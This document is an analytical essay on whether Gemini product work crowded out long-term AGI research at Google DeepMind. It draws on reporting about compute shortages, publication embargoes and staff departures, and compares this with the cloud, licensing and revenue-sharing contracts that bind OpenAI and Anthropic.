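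DeepMind moved some scientists from biology to Gemini, its main product, but there is no public count of how many went there and how many went to other science. Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* points out that AlphaFold had largely done what its creators set out to do. Researchers elsewhere were already building on it. DeepMind would probably have given some of the team new work by 2026 even if it had no products.

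### Competition for chips

Andrew Dai, a Google researcher, found a problem with images that neither Gemini nor its rivals could solve, and wanted to build AI that understood pictures better. He told Bloomberg he soon concluded that he could not get enough computing power inside Google, so he left. He and other current and former employees said that chips went mostly to people on high-priority projects such as improving Gemini.

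Dai's case comes closest to passing the test. He had a research idea that was obviously relevant to general intelligence, and he would have pursued it at Google if the chips had been available. But he seems to have judged his chances from talking to colleagues, so it isn't certain that Google would have refused him. Every laboratory also has to turn down some ideas, and Google may have expected more progress towards AGI from a better Gemini.

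Others left for the same reason. Hoodline (2026) reports that several former employees founded companies so that they could buy or guarantee the compute they needed. Pichai told investors that the company was "compute constrained in the near term".

Serving Gemini's users accounts for some of the chip shortage. In Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, Hassabis said that a laboratory now had to balance serving users with training models. But The Next Web's *Google Cloud is booming by selling the AI chips its own researchers* reports that some researchers also go without chips that Google Cloud supplies to outside customers, a business separate from DeepMind's product work.

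Kan and colleagues estimate that Google is selling more than 20% of the TPUs it ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027 directly to Anthropic, on top of those it rents out. They object most to the long contracts, which prevent Google from taking the chips back for DeepMind. By contrast, they think Meta and SpaceX are selling spare capacity in ways that let the companies reclaim it for research.

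Whether these sales displace research depends on the time frame. Over several years, the money from customers helps Google pay for chips it might not otherwise have built. But the supply is nearly fixed over a few months, so a chip that goes to a customer is one that a researcher can't use. Google plans its allocations years ahead but can change priorities with little notice, according to a source cited in The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*. Google has never published how it splits compute between research, products and cloud customers, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much AGI research lost.

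### The publication limits

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The new rules required several approvals and included a six-month embargo, according to Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). The embargo applied to some strategically sensitive papers on generative AI. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

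Besides protecting useful techniques from competitors, DeepMind had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's, researchers said, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

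An embargo delays the publication of finished research, so it doesn't in itself displace research. DeepMind also had a reason for secrecy that didn't depend on having its own chatbot, since its Chinchilla results had been useful to competitors.

The limits could still reduce research later. Scientists who care about publishing may go elsewhere, and Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's recruitment had worsened around the time it tightened the rules. Many other things changed then too, including how much rivals were paying. The rules also make the paper count a poor measure of research from 2025 onwards, because if DeepMind publishes less, it may be doing less research or keeping more of it secret.

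### Hassabis's regret

Hassabis told the *Guardian* in the summer of 2025 that he would have preferred to keep AI in the laboratory for longer, according to Crouse (2025) in *AI Will Be ’10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution’*. The following year, Cleo Abram read part of the remark back to him in *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*. In her version, he would have left AI in the lab and "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that". Abram also described how DeepMind had gone from science to running Google's AI products, and asked what it had gained and lost. He said her description matched how it had felt from the inside.

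His answer described a slower, more collaborative route to AGI that he would have preferred. It is often misread as an admission that products got in the way of AGI. He would have liked the best scientists to work on it together, as at the physics laboratory CERN, and to make sure they understood each step before taking the next, which might have taken ten or even twenty years longer. Meanwhile, specialised systems like AlphaFold would have delivered cures and new materials. He told Abram that the commercial race had brought much faster progress, and that millions of users had tested the models in ways no laboratory could.

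By his own account, the race that followed ChatGPT displaced caution and scientific applications while bringing AGI closer. He blamed that race rather than any demand from Google, though he still worked for Google when he said it.

Hassabis may have been less accepting in private. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Demis Hassabis reportedly 'deeply frustrated' by Google AI Deepmind merger* summarises a report in The Information that he was unhappy with Google's focus on commercialising AI and had considered leaving before the merger. It also says that he made organisational changes to restore the importance of pure research, so he evidently still had some power to protect it.

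Products took up much of Demis Hassabis's time, which he described as "about half and half" between research and improving the app, according to Turing Post. The Next Web reported that he also ran Isomorphic Labs in what he called a second workday, starting at about ten at night. There are no comparable estimates for the other senior researchers, only job titles and anecdotes.

### Gemini as the route to AGI

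Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu both reject the idea that Gemini competes with AGI research. Hassabis called Gemini "a key component of what we see as an eventual AGI system" in remarks quoted by Turing Post, and said DeepMind's world models, which simulate how an environment changes, also use it. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he presented AI agents, the current commercial priority, as a practice run for AGI. Kavukcuoglu told staff in August 2026 that they would deliver the plans for Gemini "as we progress toward AGI", according to Axios.

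If they are right, moving a researcher to Gemini adds to AGI research. Results in mathematics are good evidence for this. In 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and reached silver-medal standard. A year later a version of Gemini, a general model, solved five working in ordinary language and reached gold-medal standard. This is what one would expect if Gemini was the better route to general ability.

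AlphaEvolve is another example. Gemini models propose changes to a computer program, and the system runs and automatically scores each new version, then builds on the best ones. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025, it reported that a scheduling method the system had found was recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one of the operations used to train Gemini 23% faster, which shortened training by 1%. These savings were modest, but they came from research that depended on Gemini, and they freed some compute at a company that was short of it.

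Other long-term work also continued. Genie, a family of world models that generate environments a user can explore, first appeared in 2024, and Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025. Hassabis told Semafor that an AGI would have to understand the physical world, and that Google Maps was already using Genie to improve Street View (*Google exec Demis Hassabis predicts we're at the foothills of the singularity*). In biology, DeepMind released AlphaGenome, which predicts whether a change to a single letter of DNA is likely to be harmful.

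AlphaFold is weaker evidence that research continued after the merger, because most of the work on it came before. The judges of an international competition recognised AlphaFold2 as a solution to the protein-folding problem in November 2020, according to the University of Cambridge. AlphaTensor, which found faster ways to multiply matrices, also came before the merger, in 2022. Genie, AlphaEvolve and the Olympiad systems all became public after the merger, although some of the work behind them may have started before it.

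The argument that work on Gemini is AGI research applies to only some of what DeepMind's staff do for the product. Training a model to reason better is AGI research by almost any definition, but answering programmers' complaints about AI Studio and making a model cheap enough for hundreds of millions of people to use are not.

Hassabis also doubts that today's methods are enough. In an interview published by CMSWire in January 2026, he said that AGI might need one or two more big breakthroughs, perhaps in memory or in continual learning (learning that continues after training). In Versolexis' *The future of intelligence*, he describes current models as very impressive in some ways and still pretty basic in others. Better memory and reliability would please the app's users, so product teams have good reasons to support that research. Researchers would have a harder time getting chips for an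 unfamiliar idea with no quick benefit for Gemini, as Dai found, and a breakthrough might well start out as such an idea.

### Science, engineering and the slow start on language models

*Book review* offers a different explanation for DeepMind's lost time. Drawing on Mallaby's history, it argues that Hassabis's preference for science over engineering hurt DeepMind, for example by making it slow to start on very large models around 2019. OpenAI, by contrast, revered its engineers, which was one of the things its co-founder Ilya Sutskever loved about it.

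For the years before 2023, the beliefs of DeepMind's leaders about which research was promising explain its research choices more convincingly than product work does. Those beliefs guided the whole research division, so they could have stopped DeepMind from training a very large language model in 2019. A few dozen people working on Maps and YouTube could not have done that.

Hassabis reasonably answers that he was agnostic about methods and pursued several at once, including language models, reinforcement learning in the style of DeepMind's game-playing programs, and designs inspired by the brain. According to TeamDay's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, DeepMind moved resources to larger models when they began to show results. A laboratory that put everything into language models in 2018 might have looked foolish if the models had stopped improving. The broader approach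 also produced AlphaFold.

The delay was also fairly short. DeepMind had Gopher by 2021 and Chinchilla by 2022, and Hassabis told Abram that it had systems fairly equivalent to ChatGPT when ChatGPT came out. By then DeepMind was behind mainly in releasing its systems. Hassabis explained to the *Guardian* that people can be so close to their own technology that they see its flaws and miss its uses.

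If the reviewer is right that DeepMind had neglected large-scale engineering, product work may even have helped AGI research after 2023, because serving Gemini to the public forced DeepMind to value that engineering. Hassabis has credited the faster pace since the merger partly to working more like a startup, so he seems to accept some of the criticism.

### Whether competition left a choice

Another defence of DeepMind's change is that any laboratory in its position would have had to release products. Mallaby writes that laboratories lost their incentives to move gradually once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, and he leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. Five months after ChatGPT's release, Hassabis told Mallaby that it was "wartime" and that OpenAI and Microsoft had parked their tanks on the lawn. In 2026, at an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026),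 Hassabis still described the competition as the most ferocious in history and worried about a race to the bottom among the top laboratories.

The failed plan for independence supports this argument. Hoffman pledged $1 billion, but DeepMind's UK company spent £717m, or roughly $900m, in 2019. At that rate, the pledge would have covered little more than a year, even without the cost of a model like Gemini. An independent DeepMind would soon have needed customers or more investors, and the investors would have expected it to find customers eventually.

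*Book review* questions whether the race was inevitable. It says OpenAI released ChatGPT hastily because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to release a similar product. If so, the race could easily have started later. But it would probably have started eventually, since several laboratories had similar chatbots and any of them could have released one first.

Competition explains why DeepMind took on so much product work, but that work could still have displaced research, even if DeepMind had no choice about it. Competition does weaken the case against Google in particular, because an independent DeepMind might also have lost researchers to products. Some of the pressure could have come from Hassabis himself. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that his desire to win the race distorts DeepMind's mission.

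### The argument over coding

By the summer of 2026, some of DeepMind's engineers were complaining that Google had chosen the wrong products. Three blamed the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro on too little priority for coding. One told Nolan that the mistakes began in the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat while rivals were getting ahead in coding and in agents that carry out long tasks. The engineer said that by the time a company notices such a mistake, months have passed and the problem has become political.

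Google acknowledged that it needed to improve in both areas and said its teams were focused on them, but it didn't address the claim about search and chat.

Google had not ignored coding entirely. In July 2025, during the summer the engineer complained about, it made a deal with the coding company Windsurf to build its own platform for coding agents. Kan and colleagues mention the deal but think little of the results so far. They also point out that the head of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had spent nine years at Google and DeepMind before leaving in July 2024. So Google may have fallen behind partly because it lost people it needed, which would have hurt it even if its priorities had been better.

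The engineer's explanation is still plausible. Chatbots threatened Google's search business, so the company had more reason to hurry with them than with coding tools, which didn't threaten anything it sold. But no published figures show how many people or chips went to each kind of work, and only one of the three engineers is quoted as blaming search and chat.

If the claim is true, it is a more serious example of displacement than the complaints about open-ended research, because AI that writes good code can help build the next AI. A laboratory that neglects coding slows its research as well as its product. But OpenAI and Anthropic became strong in coding by selling it as a product. Google's mistake would have been to protect its existing products at the expense of a newer one, and a laboratory with no products might not have prioritized coding either.

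### Why people left in 2026

In June 2026, two of DeepMind's best-known researchers announced within a day of each other that they were leaving for competitors. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of Gemini, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who had led AlphaFold and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, went to Anthropic, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed him. David Silver, who led much of DeepMind's work on reinforcement learning, including AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

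Zeki's figures suggest that these were part of a wider change. DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. The comparison with its rivals is imperfect because the periods differ:

| Laboratory | Arrivals per departure | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
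| Meta | 3 (2025) | – |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

Anthropic's ratio was bound to look favorable because a young company has few long-serving employees who might want a change. DeepMind was also still gaining people overall.

The number of specialists in language models and related systems at DeepMind is probably rising, though their share of the staff may be falling. Zeki reports a "net loss" of these specialists because they made up 19.2% of leavers and only 15.6% of joiners. But if two people join for each one who leaves, about 31 specialists arrive and 19 go for every 100 leavers. Zeki also found that DeepMind was gaining ground in robotics and machine learning for science, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Gemini had displaced all other work.

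Where people went after leaving DeepMind doesn't suggest that they were generally avoiding product work. Of those who left in the year before Zeki's analysis, 60% went to three companies that were also competing to sell or promote AI products: 25% to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. By July 2025, according to Crouse, Microsoft had hired about two dozen DeepMind employees for a team that builds consumer products such as Copilot.

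Money better explains many of the departures. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were hurrying to join companies that had not yet gone public, hoping their shares would make them rich. Google offered some staff large bonuses to stay. A researcher who wanted to escape commercial pressure would have had little reason to choose OpenAI, so Shazeer's move in particular provides almost no evidence about displacement.

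Burnout is harder to separate from product work. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because of the feeling that DeepMind had to catch up, and that pressure came from the race to improve Gemini. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) treats poor morale as a reason for Google's weak position, but poor morale was probably also a result of it, since people don't enjoy falling behind. Employees might have been happier doing the same product work at a company that was winning.

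Defence contracts mattered to some employees. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose, and more than 580 employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June and named the deal as the trigger. But the deal can't account for most of the departures, because the ratio of arrivals to departures was falling from its 2023 level well before then.

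Jumper's case is the most ambiguous. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* quotes his farewell, in which he thanked Hassabis for taking a chance on him and made no complaint. Tech Defused's *Google loses a second AI star in a week* says he had been working on Google's coding team. If that is right, DeepMind had moved the leader of its most celebrated scientific project to the product area where it was furthest behind. But Jumper may have wanted the change, since coding was one of the most active fields in AI and he then chose a company known for its coding work.

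Silver fits the displacement account better. He had spent nearly 13 years on reinforcement learning, the method DeepMind built its early reputation on, and he left to start a research company instead of joining a rival's product team. Hurd told Nolan that an unusually large number of the more research-minded staff were doing the same and taking friends with them. But investors were offering such founders more than $1 billion before they had a product, and a researcher with that offer might have left even if DeepMind had never built a chatbot.

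## Commercial duties of OpenAI and Anthropic compared

OpenAI and Anthropic, DeepMind's main rivals, also do work that benefits large technology companies, but under contract. Both are partnered laboratories, meaning companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google fund them and supply much of their compute without wholly owning them. These partners can't reassign the laboratories' researchers, so one might expect a partnership to protect long-term research better than Google's ownership has.

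### What a contract can require

Contracts between a laboratory and its partner create four main duties:

- Licensing: the laboratory lets the partner use its models or methods in the partner's own products.
- Distribution: the laboratory sells its models through the partner's cloud service, and sometimes only there.
- Compute purchases: the laboratory promises to buy a certain amount of computing from the partner.
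- Revenue sharing: the laboratory pays the partner a percentage of its sales.

The commercial duties of OpenAI and Anthropic don't let their partners choose what researchers work on, whereas Google can make that choice at DeepMind. Google moved the Streams team out of the laboratory in 2019, merged the rest of the laboratory with Google Brain in 2023 and later put the merged unit in charge of the Gemini app. A contract also has a defined scope and usually an end date, and a laboratory can negotiate both before signing.

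The duties affect research in different ways. Licensing a finished model takes little of the researchers' time, though the laboratory loses some control over how people use it. Distribution takes more engineering, because the model has to run on the partner's systems. A promise to buy compute creates a bill that the laboratory must pay even if its research is going badly, and revenue sharing makes that bill harder to pay. If a laboratory hands over a share s of its sales, then

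sales needed = cost ÷ (1 − s).

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. At that rate, it needs $125 in sales to cover $100 of research, not counting the cost of serving customers.

### OpenAI and Microsoft before the October 2025 revision

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI (2019) said it made the deal because it needed a lot of money for compute. The obvious way to get that money was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus", so OpenAI planned instead to license some of its pre-AGI technology, with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling it. OpenAI would also move its services to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, and the two companies would build new supercomputing systems together (Microsoft, 2019).

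OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that the company had "the option but not the obligation to license any given technology". As he described it, the partnership with Microsoft was meant to pay for research and keep it separate from product work.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, and its obligations to Microsoft grew as Microsoft's investment rose past $13 billion. Windows Central reported that by January 2025 Microsoft had the right to use OpenAI's models and infrastructure in products such as its assistant Copilot. OpenAI's API ran only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

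That month Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity and took a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could go elsewhere only if Microsoft turned the work down. Microsoft (2025) also wrote that it had approved OpenAI's ability to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training, so OpenAI had apparently needed Microsoft's consent to build computers for its own research. This contractual requirement limited OpenAI's research, although Google had stronger control over DeepMind's compute.

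Microsoft's commercial rights covered OpenAI's technology short of AGI, and OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI. Fortune (2025) described this power as possible leverage for ending or changing Microsoft's rights, and reported that Microsoft worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

### The terms since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft signed a new agreement as OpenAI reorganised its business. Microsoft's stake became about 27%, worth roughly $135 billion (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft announced an amendment to the agreement in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

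| Duty | July 2019 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Microsoft is preferred partner for technology short of AGI | Models and products to 2032, exclusive until AGI | Models and products to 2032, not exclusive |
| Distribution | OpenAI moves its services to Azure | API only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
| Compute purchases | Microsoft is exclusive cloud provider | $250 billion more of Azure services, no right of first refusal | Microsoft is primary cloud partner |
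| Revenue sharing | None announced | Until a panel verifies AGI | To 2030, with a cap, whatever OpenAI's technical progress |

Under the October terms, a panel of independent experts had to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products afterwards. Verification would still have ended the revenue sharing and the Azure exclusivity. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which otherwise ran until 2030. Microsoft could now pursue AGI on its own. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, it had to stay within compute limits that were far above what leading models then needed.

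The licence covered OpenAI's research methods as well as its products. Sharing methods may take researchers little time, but it lets the partner, by then a competitor, benefit from research that OpenAI has not put into any product.

In February 2026 OpenAI took on duties to a second large partner. Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion, $35 billion of it only when certain conditions were met, according to OpenAI (2026). OpenAI added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion agreement to buy Amazon's cloud services, and promised to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chip capacity. Amazon's cloud became the only outside cloud to sell Frontier, OpenAI's system for managing teams of AI agents. The companies also agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's customer-facing applications. This duty is the most like DeepMind's work for Google, because it can involve OpenAI's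 engineers in another company's products.

The Azure exclusivity also seems to have influenced what OpenAI built with Amazon. In a joint statement published by OpenAI (2026) on the same day, Microsoft and OpenAI stressed that Azure remained the only host for "stateless" APIs, which require the customer's software to resend the whole context with every request. OpenAI and Amazon were building a "stateful" environment, which keeps the context between requests. *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* points out that this difference had a legal purpose, since a stateful environment fell outside Microsoft's rights. OpenAI also had a good technical argument for it, because stored context makes it easier for agents to use several tools, wait for people's approval and resume after interruptions.

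Two months later, Microsoft gave up the exclusivity. In return, it stopped paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resold, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). OpenAI's own payments would continue to 2030 regardless of its technical progress. Willison (2026), who traced the AGI clause through OpenAI's published texts, took this to mean that the clause no longer applied. In February, the companies had said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged.

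DeepMind's founders also wanted legal limits on what Google could do with their technology, but failed to get the autonomy they sought. OpenAI obtained such a limit, then gave up most of it in negotiations. OpenAI probably lost little of practical value in April 2026, because Microsoft's licence already ran to 2032 with or without AGI, and a capped payment with an end date is easier to plan around than one that depends on a disputed milestone.

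Microsoft now earns a lot from supplying OpenAI's computing, without asking OpenAI for any product work. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total. That was more than Microsoft made from search and advertising, which includes Bing, one of the main products it wanted OpenAI's models for.

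### Anthropic and its three cloud partners

Anthropic published the main terms of its contracts in October 2026, in the prospectus for its November share offering. Until then, outsiders could not tell whether the sums in press reports were minimum payments or upper limits. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that one earlier report had put Anthropic's commitment to Google's cloud at $200 billion over five years. The prospectus gave a minimum of about $114.5 billion over just more than seven years, though the two figures may not cover the same agreements.

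Anthropic raised that minimum to $121.3 billion in an amended version on 2 November. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) summarises the amended version, and the yearly averages below are Sean's.

| Partner | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
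| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |

Anthropic owes these amounts even if it doesn't use the capacity. If it had used only $100 billion of Google's services by July 2033, it would have to pay Google most or all of the remaining $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments. It can end the agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, but it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

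The three minimums come to $276.2 billion, about 31% of the $895.4 billion of computing and infrastructure Anthropic has signed for. Some of the rest is flexible. For example, Anthropic's agreements with SpaceXAI could cost up to $120.5 billion, but either side can cancel them on 90 days' notice from early 2027. Even so, Anthropic has several large suppliers, whereas DeepMind has depended on Google alone since 2014.

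Some of the agreements also tie Anthropic to particular chips. It has promised to buy more capacity on Google's TPUs for delivery between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion on top of the minimum. Broadcom, which leases chips to Anthropic, has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of the rent in notes instead of cash. The notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). In 2024, Anthropic also agreed to train its models on Amazon's Trainium chips. Its engineers therefore have to spend time making the same models work on different hardware, but the laboratory is less dependent on any one supplier.

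Distribution through cloud companies has become much more important to Anthropic. Their marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion, through companies that Anthropic also names as competitors. The cloud companies keep part of what customers pay, but Anthropic counts the full payment as revenue and records their portion as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*.

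A cloud company takes a portion of the Claude sales it handles. This is the closest thing in Anthropic's reported terms to OpenAI's revenue sharing, but it is narrower. Microsoft's share also covers revenue from OpenAI's partnerships with other clouds, according to the joint statement of February 2026.

Licensing is harder to compare because the published record is incomplete. Zinner reports that Google, Amazon and Microsoft all buy Anthropic's models for their own use or products. The published terms give them nothing like Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and research methods. But Rijo's list of the contracts filed with the prospectus includes no cloud-hosting agreement, and Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial documents it did file.

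### Money with conditions, but no votes

Google and Amazon have promised Anthropic more money if it meets certain conditions. Google bought about $10 billion of shares under an agreement signed in March 2026 and will provide up to $20 billion more, depending partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. If Anthropic misses the revenue targets, Google can defer that part of the funding. Amazon will provide up to $15 billion more, in $5 billion installments, as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity.

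A revenue target is a kind of product obligation. Anthropic can meet it with any product, but not with research it can't sell. The targets are among the details Anthropic blacked out. They probably don't constrain it much, since it says it has historically exceeded them, and it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It could lose all of Google's $20 billion and still have several years to change course, provided its customers kept paying.

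The partners also have little formal control. According to *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Amazon can own at most 12% of Anthropic and Google at most 14.99%, both in non-voting shares, though either investor can waive its own cap. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports that the co-founders' company has 50.1% of the ordinary shareholder votes. A separate trust, whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects most of the directors.

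Google therefore has very different powers over DeepMind and Anthropic. It could put Kavukcuoglu in charge of DeepMind, have him report to Pichai and make him responsible for both research and products. With Anthropic, it can defer an investment or enforce a cloud contract.

### Bing, Alexa and Google Search

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each put a laboratory's model into a product they already owned, so the arrangements can be compared more directly.

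Microsoft launched a version of Bing with an OpenAI model in February 2023 and later renamed its chatbot Copilot. The launch was Microsoft's decision, since Bing was its product. OpenAI trained the model, and Microsoft's engineers connected it to Bing's search results and ran the service. It is less certain whether OpenAI could have refused. Under the 2019 agreement, as Brockman described it, OpenAI could have. By January 2025 it probably could not, because Microsoft had a right to use the models in its own products. Windows Central lists that right among the terms kept from the previous agreement, so Microsoft may already have had it when it launched the new Bing. If so, OpenAI could have declined to give extra help but could not have withheld the model.

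In February 2025, Amazon announced Alexa+, a new version of its voice assistant that used Claude alongside Amazon's own Nova models. Amazon again made the decision and built the product, and its engineers could reach Claude through Bedrock, the Amazon service that also sells the model to other companies. The published terms don't require Anthropic to develop anything for Alexa, so Anthropic could probably have refused special work. Refusing to supply Claude at all would have been riskier, because Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors and suppliers.

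Google began putting AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results in May 2024, using a version of Gemini customised for Search. DeepMind trained Gemini and the Search division, which Google has kept outside DeepMind, built the feature, but Google's executives made the decision to launch it. Hassabis could have argued for a delay, but he had no contract to support his case. Pichai was the boss of both Hassabis and the people who ran Search, and he had announced in 2023 that DeepMind's research would help power Google's next products.

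In all three cases, the laboratory trained a general model and the owner of the product fitted it into a service. A partnered laboratory doesn't necessarily do less engineering for its partner than DeepMind does for Search.

The bigger difference is that Google would have found it harder than Amazon to replace a supplier that refused. If Anthropic had refused, it would have lost a customer, but Amazon could still have run its assistant on its own models or bought others, and it later arranged for OpenAI to supply customised ones. Google had merged its two main AI laboratories, so if DeepMind had refused to supply Gemini, Google would have had to buy a model from a competitor or build a second laboratory. That gave it a strong reason not to accept a refusal.

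### Customers in place of a parent

DeepMind never had to find its own customers. Fees from other Alphabet companies have covered its UK company's costs since 2020, and before that Google forgave its debts. OpenAI and Anthropic have no parent company to cover their costs. They can raise money from investors, but they have to pay cloud companies, and their investors expect sales.

OpenAI knew in 2019 that selling products would change its focus, and some of its researchers later said that it had. Jan Leike, who co-led its work on controlling AI more capable than people, resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. He was well placed to know what his team received, but he didn't say whether the compute it lacked was used to serve customers or to train other models. If it was used for training,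 his team had lost out to other research.

The best evidence of strain at Anthropic is financial. Demand for its products Claude Code and Cowork surprised the company in 2026, and it scrambled to sign computing deals, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Clinched $517 Billion in Compute Deals in 11 Months*. Its third-quarter computing bill rose by about 77% from the previous quarter, to $9.9 billion, while revenue rose by 47%, to $17.0 billion. Its operating result went from a $974 million profit to a $567 million loss. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this change to $5 billion of computing that Anthropic bought on short-term deals.

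Anthropic's bills are also much more predictable than its income. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay according to how much they use, and many of its customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes the company's warning that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In June it had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, but at the end of September it owed more than six times as much, $69.8 billion, over the following twelve months. A laboratory in that position can't easily take its best engineers off a successful product to work on an idea that may produce results in ten years.

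None of this proves that research lost out, because the same sales also paid for research. Anthropic's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much. Zinner reports that computing and infrastructure cost about twice Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2025 and 55% of it a year later. Kahn gives the growth in revenue and in the cost of serving customers. Together, they imply the following:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
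|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.2 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Computing and infrastructure | $2.3 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.0 billion | $2.4 billion |
| Computing left for other uses | $1.3 billion | $6.6 billion |

The last row may be a little low because it counts the whole cost of serving customers as computing. The remainder, which grew about fivefold in a year, presumably went mostly to research and training. Kahn gives a higher figure for research computing, $9.7 billion. That is more than Zinner's percentage implies for all computing, so it may include other research costs, such as salaries. By either account, Anthropic spent far more on developing models than on running them for customers.

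This strongly supports the argument that revenue buys compute, but investors also deserve some of the credit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, so it could have paid for the first half's research from investors' money alone. Investors probably would not have provided nearly as much to a laboratory with no products. In 2019 Microsoft's $1 billion was enough to make OpenAI a well-funded laboratory. Reid Hoffman pledged the same amount to make DeepMind independent. That sum would have paid for about eleven weeks of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2025, and about three weeks a year later.

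Commercial pressure may affect which research these laboratories pursue more than how much they do. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic therefore has both commercial and scientific motives for that kind of research. It also had no search engine to protect, so it could concentrate on coding tools, which its own researchers can use. The commercial motive is weaker for research with no obvious use in the next model. Anthropic's computing totals don't separate such research from training the next Claude, just as Google's don't separate it from work on Gemini.
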